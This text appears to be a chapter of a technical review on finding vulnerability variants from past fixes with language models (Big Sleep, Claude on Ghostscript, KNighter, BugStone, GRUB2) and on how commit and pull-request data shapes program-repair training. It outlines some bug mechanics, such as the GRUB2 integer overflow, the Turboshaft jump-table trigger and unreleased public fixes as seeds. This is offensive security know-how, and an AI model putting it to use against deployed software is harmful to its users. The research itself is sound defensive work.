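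Park and Yun also tested how reliably their agent could find a bug again from the same seed. They took the seeds behind 21 bugs it had found and ran each one five more times. The most reliable version of the agent found the original bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, and it missed six of the bugs in all five attempts. Even these seeds failed about 70% of the time, so a researcher who tried one only once would probably have concluded that it was useless.

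## Finding siblings of past fixes with newer models, 2025 and 2026

A fixed bug's siblings are other places in the code with the same mistake, and a sibling that nobody has fixed yet is a variant. To look for siblings in the SQLite experiment, researchers at Google Project Zero selected the seed commits and put each one in Big Sleep's prompt. By early 2026, a model could search a project's history and choose a seed itself. Other researchers looked for siblings by having models extract bug patterns from a hundred or more past fixes, then searching the whole Linux kernel for each pattern.

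### Claude and the Ghostscript history

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described vulnerabilities the model had found in open-source software. To test the model for the company, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put it in a simulated computer with the latest version of each project. They gave it ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but didn't tell it how to use them or how to find vulnerabilities.

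One of the projects was Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude fuzzed it and then read the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the Git history and soon found a commit related to security. According to Cyber Security News, the commit concerned bounds checks on a stack in the code that handles fonts. Claude read the change to see what had been wrong, then looked for other places that called the same function and might still have the problem. It found one and confirmed the flaw by building a file that crashed Ghostscript.

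The fix and the variant involved the same function and the same kind of missing protection, so this was variant analysis in a stricter sense than the SQLite run, where the seed and the new bug had different causes. ReDeBug and VUDDY search for copied code, so they could have found the variant only if its code closely matched the code from before the fix.

This is only one example. Carlini and colleagues described two other discoveries in detail, and neither came from a past fix. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, Claude searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it relied on its knowledge of a compression algorithm. The team had validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities by then, but did not say how many Claude found by starting from a commit. It also did not report how long Claude spent on fuzzing and reading before giving up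 on them, so the commit history may only have helped Claude find sooner a bug it would have found anyway.

Two weeks later, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026) pointed readers of a security mailing list to the commit that appeared to fix the Ghostscript variant. The commit was public, but no Ghostscript release included it yet, and the flaw did not seem to have a CVE identifier. Anyone could have used the new fix as a seed while users were still running the vulnerable version. A collection of security fixes that relies on CVE identifiers, as VUDDY's did, would have missed the fix.

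### Writing a checker from a fix

A model can easily look at every caller of a function when there are a few dozen, but `devm_kzalloc`, which reserves memory for device drivers, appears more than 7,000 times in the Linux kernel. It returns NULL if no memory is available, and a driver that uses the result without checking it can crash. Linux developers had fixed this mistake at least six times since 2017, each time in one place.

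Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, avoided the cost by having a language model write a static checker, a program that examines code without running it. Once the checker exists, an ordinary computer can run it on the whole kernel. KNighter makes one in four steps:

1. The model reads a fix commit and the complete function that it changed, and describes the bug pattern.
2. It plans how a checker could detect that pattern.
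3. It writes the checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, an existing tool that follows the possible paths through a program, and corrects any errors that stop the checker from compiling.
4. KNighter runs the checker on the code from before and after the fix, and keeps it only if it gives fewer warnings on the fixed version.

In the last step, the fix pair tests the checker, much as Calder's `test_label_too_long` tests a repair. This guards against the model misreading the fix, but the checker may still raise false alarms elsewhere in the kernel. KNighter therefore has another agent judge a sample of five warnings from each checker. The model revises the checker if it gives at least 20 warnings and more than one in the sample looks false.

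Yang and colleagues tried this on 61 fix commits covering ten kinds of bug. OpenAI's o3-mini produced valid checkers for 39 of them, at an average cost of $0.24 per commit, and 37 remained after the revisions. Sixteen of these found nothing in the kernel. The others led to 90 reports that the judging agent accepted. The researchers confirmed 61 of those reports by hand, which gives a false-positive rate of 32%.

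That rate depends heavily on the filtering. In a separate test on 79 reports from the unrevised checkers, only seven were real bugs. The judging agent accepted all seven, along with 22 false alarms.

With another 100 commits about missing NULL checks, KNighter found 92 new bugs in all. By the time of the paper, kernel developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 had received CVE identifiers. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, an expert-written static checker for the kernel, found none of them. Past fixes contain project-specific knowledge, such as the fact that `devm_kzalloc` can return NULL, and Yang and colleagues attribute Smatch's misses partly to its lack of such knowledge.

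One of the discoveries resembles Calder's label bug. The seed commit limited a copy to one byte less than the array's size, which left room for the zero byte that ends a string. The resulting checker found a function in the kernel's network drivers that copied a string from a user without adding the zero byte.

KNighter could not produce a valid checker for 22 of the 61 commits. Yang and colleagues attributed only two of these failures to a wrong description of the bug and 13 to faulty checker code. In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) had two newer models write 20 checkers for another missing check after `devm_kzalloc`. All 20 plans identified the mistake, but only two checkers distinguished the old code from the new.

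TyPatch therefore uses the model only to write a rule and runs the same analysis program for every rule. A rule follows a value through a series of states. For example, the result of `devm_kzalloc` starts as "maybe null", and a null check changes it to "not null". If the code being analyzed uses the value while it is still "maybe null", TyPatch reports a bug. TyPatch's rules cannot express numerical limits, so it would produce no rule from Calder's fix.

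Wang and colleagues gave 100 past Linux fixes to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote rules for 91, 74 and 84 of them, respectively. Together the rules found 559 distinct bugs in one version of the kernel, and developers have confirmed 121 of these. But only 8% to 9% of each model's reports were correct, so someone would have to read about a dozen reports to find each real bug, unless another model filtered them first.

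The researchers also ran KNighter with the same models on 38 fixes from its own test set. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, 9.1% of TyPatch's reports and 2.7% of KNighter's were correct. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 4.7% and 0.3%. These rates are for unfiltered reports, so they do not contradict KNighter's 32% false-positive rate.

Wang and colleagues then compared each of the 249 rules with the fix behind it. They judged that 13 rules misrepresented the fix, for example by tracking the wrong object. Those 13 produced 340 reports and one real bug, while the faithful rules produced the other 1,131 correct reports across the three models. This is good evidence that the discoveries came from information in the fixes, since rules that got a fix slightly wrong found almost nothing.

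### Turning one fix into a rule for the whole kernel

BugStone, the system presented in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to summarise a fix as a short rule in plain English. A simple program then lists every place in the kernel that uses the relevant function, and a language model checks whether each one breaks the rule.

One BugStone example starts from a 2016 fix. A kernel macro that creates a queue for background work can return NULL on failure, and the fix added a check for this. BugStone turned the fix into a rule that callers must check the result before using it, and found 197 places to examine. The model flagged ten of them. Manual review found that four of the ten broke the rule and that three of those four were bugs like the original.

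The full search used 135 rules. Most came from a manual review of 1,910 patches by security researchers, and the rest from groups of similar fixes among about a million kernel commits. The rules led to 148,664 places in the kernel, and Meta's Llama 4 model flagged 22,568 of them as violations. Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 and judged 246 to be real violations, a false-positive rate of about 38%. At that rate, the full list would contain roughly 13,900 real violations.

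Far fewer of these are likely to be vulnerabilities. Twenty-two of the 246 could make the kernel use an invalid pointer, and 80 could leak memory or other resources. Another 85 were type errors, such as storing a number in a variable that may be too small for it, and the rest included performance problems. Some violations were harmless because a different function handled the error. Wu and colleagues made these judgments themselves, whereas kernel developers confirmed most of KNighter's bugs. The researchers were still deciding which findings to report first, because sending thousands at once would overwhelm the developers.

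Searches based on Linux fixes can find only the kinds of mistakes that kernel programmers make. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, BugStone-E2E, that draws on many projects and 12 programming languages. It matched 19,325 serious CVE records to 2,710 security fixes and derived 1,033 rules from those fixes. One rule comes from 13 Python vulnerabilities in which a program passed outside text to the operating system's command line without making it safe.

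BugStone-E2E also tries to trigger each flaw by running the program. Across 14 programs, it reported 2,933 findings and obtained runtime evidence, such as a crash or a memory error, for 644 (22%). A finding without this evidence is not necessarily a false alarm, because the system sometimes could not set up the program to test it. Some of the 644 are not exploitable, and the system marks a finding as exploitable only if it has a working attack.

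### With and without a past fix

Wu and colleagues also measured how much a past fix helps a model recognise a similar bug. They collected 850 Linux fixes that fell into 80 recurring patterns and set aside one fix from each pattern as an example. They then gave six models the old and new code from each of the other 770 fixes, one version at a time. As in PrimeVul's pair test, a model had to judge both versions correctly, and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

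| Model | No past fix | One past fix of the same pattern | A rule drawn from that fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8% | 39.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0% | 50.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 4 | 17.3% | 63.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29.1% | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| o4-mini | 37.3% | 77.8% | 83.1% |

The models' weights did not change, so the gains came entirely from the prompt. These gains were far larger than those from training small detectors on fix pairs. The two smallest models gained least from seeing the fix, which suggests that a model needs some prior knowledge of code to use an example well. The test cannot show whether that knowledge came from fix commits or from ordinary files.

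The comparison overstates the benefit of a past fix in two ways. The researchers chose an example of the right pattern each time, while an agent with a project's history must find a useful commit among thousands. And without an example, the model had to answer the broader question of whether the code contained any bug. A fixed function may well contain another bug, and a model that found it would have been marked wrong.

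All six models did better with the rule than with the commit it came from. A commit includes details of one function, which can distract a model from the general mistake. A sentence such as "check the result of this function before using it" was therefore the most useful part, and a manual or a bug report could supply it just as well.

No published experiment appears to have run the same agent on the same project with and without its Git history. The closest is the V8 comparison by Park and Yun, whose agent found more bugs when it started from past bug reports. Repeating the Ghostscript search on copies of the project without the history would be a simple way to measure the history's effect, but it would take many runs, since a single success or failure could be luck.

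### Bootloaders and Big Sleep's later finds

Variant analysis can also start from a bug that nobody has fixed. In 2025, Microsoft reported searching GRUB2, a bootloader (a program that starts an operating system) usually used for Linux. The researchers asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, to look for problems in the code that reads one type of file system. They then asked it for the five most pressing and reviewed these by hand. Three were false alarms, one was not exploitable, and the fifth was an integer overflow worth pursuing.

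An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it. In the code for one of its file systems, GRUB2 reads the length of a file path from the disk, adds one for the final zero byte, and reserves that much memory. The length is a 64-bit number, so if an attacker sets it to the maximum, 2⁶⁴ − 1, adding one gives zero. GRUB2 then reserves no memory but still copies the path, overwriting whatever is there.

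The researchers used Copilot to find similar patterns in other GRUB2 files, and they also used fuzzing, CodeQL and manual review. They reported 11 vulnerabilities in GRUB2, six of them buffer overflows that began with an integer overflow of this kind. They suspected that other bootloaders had copied GRUB2's file system code, so they had Copilot search GitHub for similar code. The search led them to nine more vulnerabilities in U-Boot and Barebox, which start smaller devices such as routers. Microsoft estimated that Copilot saved about a week of work, but did not say how many of the 20 vulnerabilities each method had found.

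GRUB2's developers had dealt with integer overflows before and had written functions to detect them, `grub_add` and `grub_mul`, but many places in the code still used ordinary arithmetic. Someone could have started from the commits that introduced these functions and searched for those places, although Microsoft's team did not do this.

Google has revealed much less about how Big Sleep found its later bugs. In *A summer of security*, Google announced that the agent had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about. The flaw corrupted memory when a query contained more summary calculations, such as totals, than SQLite had columns for. According to SecurityWeek, SQLite's developers fixed it in late June 2025. Google said the search drew on information from its threat intelligence team but did not mention a seed commit. The agent may have learned roughly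 where to look from that information, as it would from a past fix, but Google has not published the information.

Big Sleep also found a flaw in Maglev, one of the compilers in Google's V8 engine. Maglev stores the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits. The highest number that fits is 65,535, and a program with enough variables could exceed it. Park and Yun gave this bug to their own agent, which found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another V8 compiler with different code. To trigger it, the agent combined two tables of 33,000 jumps each in a WebAssembly program. Turboshaft stored the total of 66,000 as 464, and later steps could then access memory out of bounds. As in SQLite, an assertion checked for this, but release builds leave it out.

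Big Sleep had already searched V8, but the Turboshaft variant was still there. Park and Yun's agent went through about 750 past V8 bugs in a month and found 37 distinct new ones in V8. Starting from the same past bugs, it found 18 more in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari. The causes of past bugs therefore carried over to engines that other developers had written independently.

### Why repair needs the same search

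If Calder corrects `label.c` but not `caption.c`, her repair is correct but incomplete, because the photo viewer still crashes on long captions. The same thing happens in large projects such as Linux, where developers added the missing check on the work queue macro in at least 16 commits and BugStone still found callers without it. A system that repairs programs should therefore look for siblings before it finishes.

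*SIBLINGREPAIR* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that does this for Java programs. One test case is a bug in a mathematics library that counted all of a model's parameters instead of only those free to vary. The developers had to replace `getAllParameters()` with `getUnboundParameters()` in three places. The failing test crashed at the first and never reached the other two, so a system that examined only the code run by that test would have missed them.

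SiblingRepair starts with a list of suspicious statements, ranked by how closely they are associated with failing tests. For each statement, it searches all the code that any test runs and keeps the 100 places with the most similar wording. It then narrows these down by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, produced by another model. A language model is given the remaining candidates, the failing test and the error message. It identifies which candidates share the fault and corrects them together. If that fails, SiblingRepair tries the candidates one at a time. It keeps any change that makes a test pass or lets the program run further before it fails.

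Liu and colleagues tested SiblingRepair on Defects4J, where they identified 77 bugs that needed similar changes in several places. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, SiblingRepair correctly repaired 23 of them. HERCULES, an earlier system for the same task, repaired four, and the best general repair system in the comparison repaired 13. When the researchers told the systems one of the places that needed changing, SiblingRepair repaired 29 and HERCULES still repaired four.

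HERCULES fills in fixed templates and has no language model, so much of the difference may come from DeepSeek's general ability to write code. Liu and colleagues did not test DeepSeek without the search for siblings. DeepSeek may also have memorised some of the fixes in Defects4J. To check, Liu and colleagues gave the system 17 newer sibling bugs, along with all the faulty locations. It repaired seven with DeepSeek and six with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data predates the bugs. This suggests that memorisation helped little, but the sample is very small, and five of the repaired bugs in each case came from one project.

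Passing every test is weak evidence that a repair is complete. SiblingRepair produced patches that passed every test for 454 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, but the patches were correct for only 176. For some sibling bugs, it changed only part of what needed fixing, and the tests still passed.

SiblingRepair does not use commit history, whereas HERCULES uses it to look for places that developers changed together. Liu and colleagues found that such history seldom helps. Among the sibling bugs whose failing tests did not reach every faulty place, it linked all the places in only 17% of cases. But they counted only which lines had changed together. Claude instead read one fix in the Ghostscript history to learn what had caused the bug, which can work even if no commit has ever changed both places.

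SiblingRepair also skips code that no test runs, because it cannot test changes there. This caused 18 of its 48 failures when it was given one true location. It would find the caption bug only if the photo viewer had a test that loaded a caption. BugStone needs no tests and could start from Calder's fix alone, but it would have to check every call to `memcpy` in the program.

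## How much program repair depends on commit data, 2025 and 2026

The language model in SiblingRepair had already learned to code from data that may have included many commits. The surest way to measure what commits contribute to repair would be to train the same model with and without them. Published experiments have measured this less directly. Some added pull requests to a model's training data, while others used automatically inserted bugs or recordings of agents at work. Most measured the results on SWE-bench.

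### SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of real problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A model receives an issue, which is a user's or developer's report of a problem, and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write a patch, which counts as correct if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. If Calder's photo viewer were in the benchmark, the issue might read "crashes on long labels", and `test_label_too_long` would be one of the tests.

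SWE-bench is itself made from past fixes, taken from pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Much of the work is finding the code to change, since the projects have about 3,000 files on average and a typical fix changes one or two. The two commonly used subsets are Lite, with 300 easier problems, and Verified, with 500 that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests.

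A model's score also depends on the software around it. Some systems let the model work as an agent, while others take it through a fixed workflow, such as naming the relevant files and then editing them. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified that range from 33.6% to 53.0% depending on this software. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

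Verified has also become easy for newer models. In *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four recent models solved between 69.6% and 97.0% of it. Most of the training experiments used older or smaller models with much lower scores. Those experiments are useful for the difference they show between two versions of the same model.

### From 16.4 million pull requests to 2 million

In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a mid-training dataset called Clean-PR. They downloaded 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 GitHub projects and found that most were of little use for learning to edit code. About 38% did not change any important source files, 25% seemed to come from bots, and 24.5% were never merged. Only 18.6% had none of the problems the team looked for.

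Of the remaining 3 million pull requests, the team kept those that changed at most five source files, dropped some that were too long or badly formatted, and took no more than 2,000 from any project. This left 2 million pull requests, totaling 17.7 billion tokens. CommitPack, by contrast, kept only commits that changed a single file. Clean-PR also contains new features and other improvements, because its filters did not select for bug fixes.

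Many pull requests describe the problem only by number, as in "Fixes #123". Zhu and colleagues looked up these issues and added their text. They also converted each diff into search-and-replace edits, which avoid the line numbers that gave earlier models trouble. Calder's fix would look like this:

```
label.c
[search]
    if (n == 0)
[replace]
    if (n == 0 || n >= sizeof(p->label))
```

The search text has to be the shortest passage that occurs only once in the file. If another function in `label.c` also contained `if (n == 0)`, the edit would need a neighbouring line as well. The conversion program applies the original diff to the old files, works out the edits, and applies those edits to the old files. It discards the example unless the result matches the developer's version exactly. This check doesn't test whether the pull request was correct.

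### Separating mid-training from later tuning

Zhu and colleagues mid-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model with 32 billion parameters, on Clean-PR. They then tuned it on 75,082 examples of finding the right files, finding the right functions and writing the patch. For comparison, they gave the same tuning to a model with no mid-training and to one mid-trained on pull requests prepared much as they were for StarCoder2. That data used plain diffs, kept configuration files and did not link pull requests to their issues.

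| Mid-training | Later tuning | Patches that apply (Verified) | Solved (Verified) | Solved (Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen's own instruction-tuned version) | None | 77.6% | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| None | Yes | 81.8% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| StarCoder2-style, 17.4 billion tokens | Yes | 82.4% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
| Clean-PR, Python only, 3.8 billion tokens | Yes | 94.4% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Clean-PR, all languages, 17.7 billion tokens | Yes | 95.2% | 30.6% | 24.3% |

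The paper's headline gains, 12.3 points on Verified and 13.6 on Lite, are the differences between the first and last rows, so they include the effects of both mid-training and tuning. With the same tuning, mid-training on Clean-PR added 13 points on each benchmark (last row against second). Tuning alone made almost no difference compared with Qwen's own version.

However, the StarCoder2-style data, with nearly as many tokens, added only 2.8 points on Verified. How the team selected and presented the pull requests therefore mattered more than simply having them. In a separate test on the Python data, replacing search-and-replace edits with diffs lowered the Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it to 25.7%.

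Some of the gain came from learning to format edits correctly. Without mid-training, the model solved 17.6% of issues and 81.8% of its patches could be applied, so about 22% of the usable patches succeeded. At that rate, raising the share of usable patches to 95.2% would have brought the score to about 20.5%. Better formatting can therefore explain roughly three of the 13 points. The other ten presumably reflect better editing and searching, since the model also named the right files and lines more often.

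The later tuning mattered more once the model had learned from Clean-PR. Some of the tuning examples included files and functions that another model had wrongly picked out as relevant, so that the model would learn to leave them alone. Without those examples, the best model scored 27.4% instead of 30.6%.

Zhu and colleagues then turned the models into agents by tuning them on 491 recorded sessions instead. With this tuning, Clean-PR raised the score on Verified by 5.2 points (from 19.5% to 24.7%), compared with 13 points before. An agent edits files with its own tools, so a model gains less from having practised one format. The smaller gain is therefore better evidence that the models learned something about repair from pull requests.

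These comparisons have two gaps. No model received the same amount of extra training on ordinary code, so some of the benefit may have come simply from more training. The tuning examples also came from real issues and their fixes, so even the model without mid-training had learned from thousands of fixes.

### Commits as a record of steps

Kimi-Dev is a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) mid-trained the model on pull requests in two forms. They presented each pull request as one final change in about 50 billion tokens. In another 20 billion, they kept the separate commits in order, so the model read a developer's message, then the matching change, then the next message. They chose the second form because it resembles how an agent works, with a thought followed by an action.

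They also turned some pull requests into imitation agent sessions. A model first searched the project for the files to change. The team then inserted a step in which the agent opened a wrong file and remarked that it did not need editing. The developer's real commits followed, with each message rewritten as the agent's reasoning and each change as a call to an editing tool. If Calder had fixed `label.c` in one commit and `caption.c` in the next, the session would show an agent making both repairs in that order. Her explanation would appear as the agent's reasoning, even if it did not describe how she had found the bug.

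The synthetic material and the examples of reasoning about which files to edit came to about 20 billion tokens in total. The model was trained on them four times, so they made up more than half of the roughly 150 billion tokens of mid-training. Performance improved as the team increased mid-training from 50 to 100 to 150 billion tokens, but they did not test the pull requests and the synthetic material separately.

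After mid-training, the model went through supervised tuning on examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning that rewarded patches for passing tests. To compare the stages, the team tuned the model from each one on recorded agent sessions. The fully trained model needed 100 sessions to match the original base model, Qwen2.5-72B, tuned on 5,016. The model that had only been through mid-training lagged at first but caught up with the later stages after 200 sessions. Mid-training thus seems to be the main reason the model learned quickly, and the later stages helped mostly when there were very few sessions.

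Even with all 5,016 sessions, the agent built on the base model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts at the issues in Verified (three per issue), while the one built on the fully trained model succeeded in 718. This gain of about nine percentage points is the combined effect of the pull requests, the synthetic data and both later stages.

### Rewarding a match with the developer's patch

In Kimi-Dev's reinforcement learning, a patch earned its reward by passing tests, which requires a working copy of each project. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, found a cheaper way to use past fixes. Their model reads an issue and the relevant files and proposes a patch, and a program compares the text of that patch with the one that the developer wrote. Nothing has to run. The reward is −1 if the answer has the wrong format. Otherwise it is a similarity score from Python's standard library:

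similarity = 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total length of the two patches. Identical patches score 1.

This reward can score a wrong fix above a correct one. In the photo viewer, Calder's condition was `n >= sizeof(p->label)`. A model that wrote `>` instead of `>=` would get an almost perfect score, although a 32-character label would still overflow the array. A correct check worded differently and placed on its own line would score lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the reward may discourage solutions that work equally well. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model produced almost none and improved less.

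The team gathered 24 million merged pull requests, filtered them to 11 million, and chose those linked to an issue describing a bug. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, on these problems. The model solved 41.0% of Verified, but it generated 500 candidate patches for each issue and used tests to choose among them.

A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and accepted one patch per issue.

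| Model | Correct format | Solved (Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised tuning on the same pull requests, plus other data | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (SWE-RL) | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over the original Llama came with learning the format. With voting, Llama solved about 37% of the issues for which it produced a correctly formatted answer, and the SWE-RL model solved about 36%. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Llama may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. Still, the result resembles StarCoder's, where tuning mostly helped the model use a skill it already had. The five-point advantage over supervised tuning is firmer evidence that training with the reward improved repair itself, because the SWE-RL model and the supervised model had both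 mastered the format.

In a side experiment, the same team mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 500 billion tokens of pull requests. After further tuning, the model solved 31.0% of Verified, a high score for its size at the time, but it lost some of its general abilities.

### When the model can already repair

Fine-tuning on bug fixes can also make a capable model worse. In *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025) tuned ten small models on about 129,000 Java fixes, each confined to one place in the code. They gave each model ten attempts at every bug in three benchmarks and counted the bugs for which at least one patch passed the tests. On the 163 bugs in HumanEval-Java, CodeT5-large improved from 2 repaired to 47, while the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder fell from 94 to 37. A DeepSeek model fell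 from 94 to 64, although it improved slightly on Defects4J.

Macháček and colleagues blamed overfitting and differences between the training fixes and the test bugs. Training methods that left most of each model's weights unchanged did less damage. The two stronger models had presumably learned to repair code in pretraining, and three rounds of training on narrow examples overwrote part of that skill.

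The most informative test on a strong model came from NVIDIA in October 2026. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters. The first had no mid-training. The second had mid-training on 100 billion tokens of what the team calls natural data, mainly pull requests, whole projects, commit histories and build logs. The third had the same amount of mid-training, but its data included agent traces, which are recordings of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The team then tuned all three identically on another 100 billion tokens.

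| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Natural data only | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Natural data and agent traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Natural data alone added 0.8 points on Verified, or four issues out of 500. Adding the traces raised the score another three points. Singhal and colleagues ran each training version only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so the gain from natural data can't be distinguished from no gain. After a shorter round of tuning, the model with natural data scored a point lower than the model with no mid-training.

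Natural data did somewhat better on two other measurements. If an issue counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, natural data raised the Verified score from 69.8% to 72.6%, and traces raised it only to 73.2%. But the gain from natural data was also absent after the shorter tuning. Across six agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, the average score rose from 48.1% to 49.9% with natural data and to 59.8% with traces. The traces may have mostly taught the model how to work as an agent in unfamiliar software, which the natural data contains few examples of.

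### Why NVIDIA's result does not isolate commits

The experiment never removed commits alone, so it does not show that a developer could leave them out and lose almost nothing. In the full blend, pull requests made up 40.8% of the tokens and other commit data 3%. Whole projects made up 20%, and material repeated from pretraining another 20%. The rest was traces, long documents and logs. If the pull requests helped and something else in the blend hurt, the net effect could still be near zero. The experiment also had no version with traces but no natural data, so the traces may have worked as well as they did because the model had also read the pull requests.

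The base model had also been trained on code before the experiment began. Singhal and colleagues took the whole projects from an earlier Nemotron pretraining corpus, so pretraining had probably already covered many of the same files, including past fixes. If it also included commits, the experiment measured the benefit of adding more commits to those already used in training.

Finally, 100 billion tokens of tuning may have taught the same skills as the natural data would have. This could explain much of the difference between NVIDIA's 0.8 points and the 13 points from Clean-PR. Zhu and colleagues started with a model that solved fewer than a fifth of the issues and tuned it fairly little, in the same edit format as the mid-training. Kimi-Dev's results also suggest that mid-training helps most when little tuning follows. But the studies used different models and data, so this explanation is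 a guess.

One of NVIDIA's smaller tests comes close to isolating commit data. The team mid-trained two models for 10 billion tokens, and only one received diffs and file histories, which made up half of its data. Each model was then given a file's complete history and had to write out the file's final state. The model with commit data got 29.8% of the files exactly right, compared with 1.3% for the other. The commit data taught the model to follow a long series of edits, but that skill is not the same as repair, and the team found that tests of this kind did not reliably predict how well a model would solve issues after tuning.

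To isolate the effect of commit data, a developer would have to train two models from scratch on the same number of tokens, replacing commits and pull requests with ordinary code in one of them. The developer would then have to tune both models in the same way, ideally comparing them after several amounts of tuning to see whether the difference disappears.

### Bugs planted by machine

Commits may be valuable mainly because they pair broken code with a known repair. A program can also produce such pairs by breaking working code. SWE-smith does this for 128 Python projects. It changes the code, runs the project's tests, and keeps the change if it makes at least one passing test fail. A language model then writes an issue describing the failure. The 50,000 bugs cost $1,360 to make.

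In the photo viewer, the same method could delete `|| n >= sizeof(p->label)` from the corrected code, which would bring back the original bug and make Calder's test fail. This would not require her commit, but it would depend on the check and the test that the commit added.

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of planting bugs. For each, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to repair 1,000 bugs, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 of Claude's successful sessions.

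| How the bug was planted | Uses past changes | Solved (Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | No | 5.7% |
| A program alters the code at random, for example by removing a condition | No | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description and makes a mistake | No | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | Yes | 9.2% |

Training on bugs made by undoing pull requests worked best, but the lead of 0.4 to 0.6 points is within the margin of error of almost two points either way. Random changes were about as useful for training as real history. The original issue text also made little difference. On bugs from undone pull requests, a model trained with it scored 7.8%, and one trained with machine-written text scored 7.7%. All of these scores are low, so a larger model might have shown a difference.

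The full-size version was much better at repairing real bugs. After tuning on 5,016 sessions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 40.2% of Verified, a gain of 33.4 points. Claude, whose sessions it was trained on, solved 58.2% with the same agent software. The team had collected extra sessions on bugs from undone pull requests and rewritten functions, so past code changes contributed to the final model.

### A model that breaks and repairs code

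SWE-smith relies on a stronger model to demonstrate the repairs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having one model plant bugs and then repair them. The model receives a project with the necessary software installed, but no issues and no instructions for running the tests. When it plants a bug, it also weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the bug. Later it receives the broken project and the original versions of the weakened tests, which it has to make pass. The researchers delete the Git history first so that the model cannot look up the answer.

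The model earns a reward for repairs that pass and another for planting bugs of the right difficulty. If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the second reward is:

reward = 1 − 1.8*s*  (for 0 < *s* < 1)

A bug receives a reward of 0.82 if one in ten repair attempts succeeds, and −0.8 if all or none succeed. An invalid bug receives −1. Failed repairs become new bugs for the model to work on, and these resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else.

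The method raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Meta model by 10.4 points on Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Throughout training, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning that used human-written issues and their tests from the same projects. This is the strongest evidence that planted bugs can replace real ones in the last stage of training. It is weaker evidence for the earlier stages, because the Meta model could already program well when the experiment began.

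Commit history helped even here. When Wei and colleagues just asked the model for a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and learned the least from repairing them. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better. Mixing these removals with bugs made by reading the project's Git log and undoing selected changes worked best. Wei and colleagues describe the differences as subtle, so a version without the history would probably have kept most of the gain.

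SWE-at-Scale depends much more heavily on past fixes. Chen and colleagues reversed 13,407 real fixes and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model to turn correct code into faulty code. They also trained a second version to describe a bug in words for another model to introduce. Three engineers compared the planted bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified. In 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second, they judged the planted bug more likely to occur in practice.

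Four recent models repaired 17% to 37% of the second version's bugs, far fewer than they solved in Verified. Some of that difficulty may come from machine-written issues that leave out necessary details. The results concern the quality of the tasks and do not show that a model would learn more from these bugs than from SWE-smith's random ones.

### What agent traces inherit

The NVIDIA model that had no mid-training solved 59.7% of Verified after tuning on agent traces of software work, web searches and other tasks. This result is part of the case for agent traces as a substitute, because it shows that a code model can become good at repair without a separate stage of training on pull requests.

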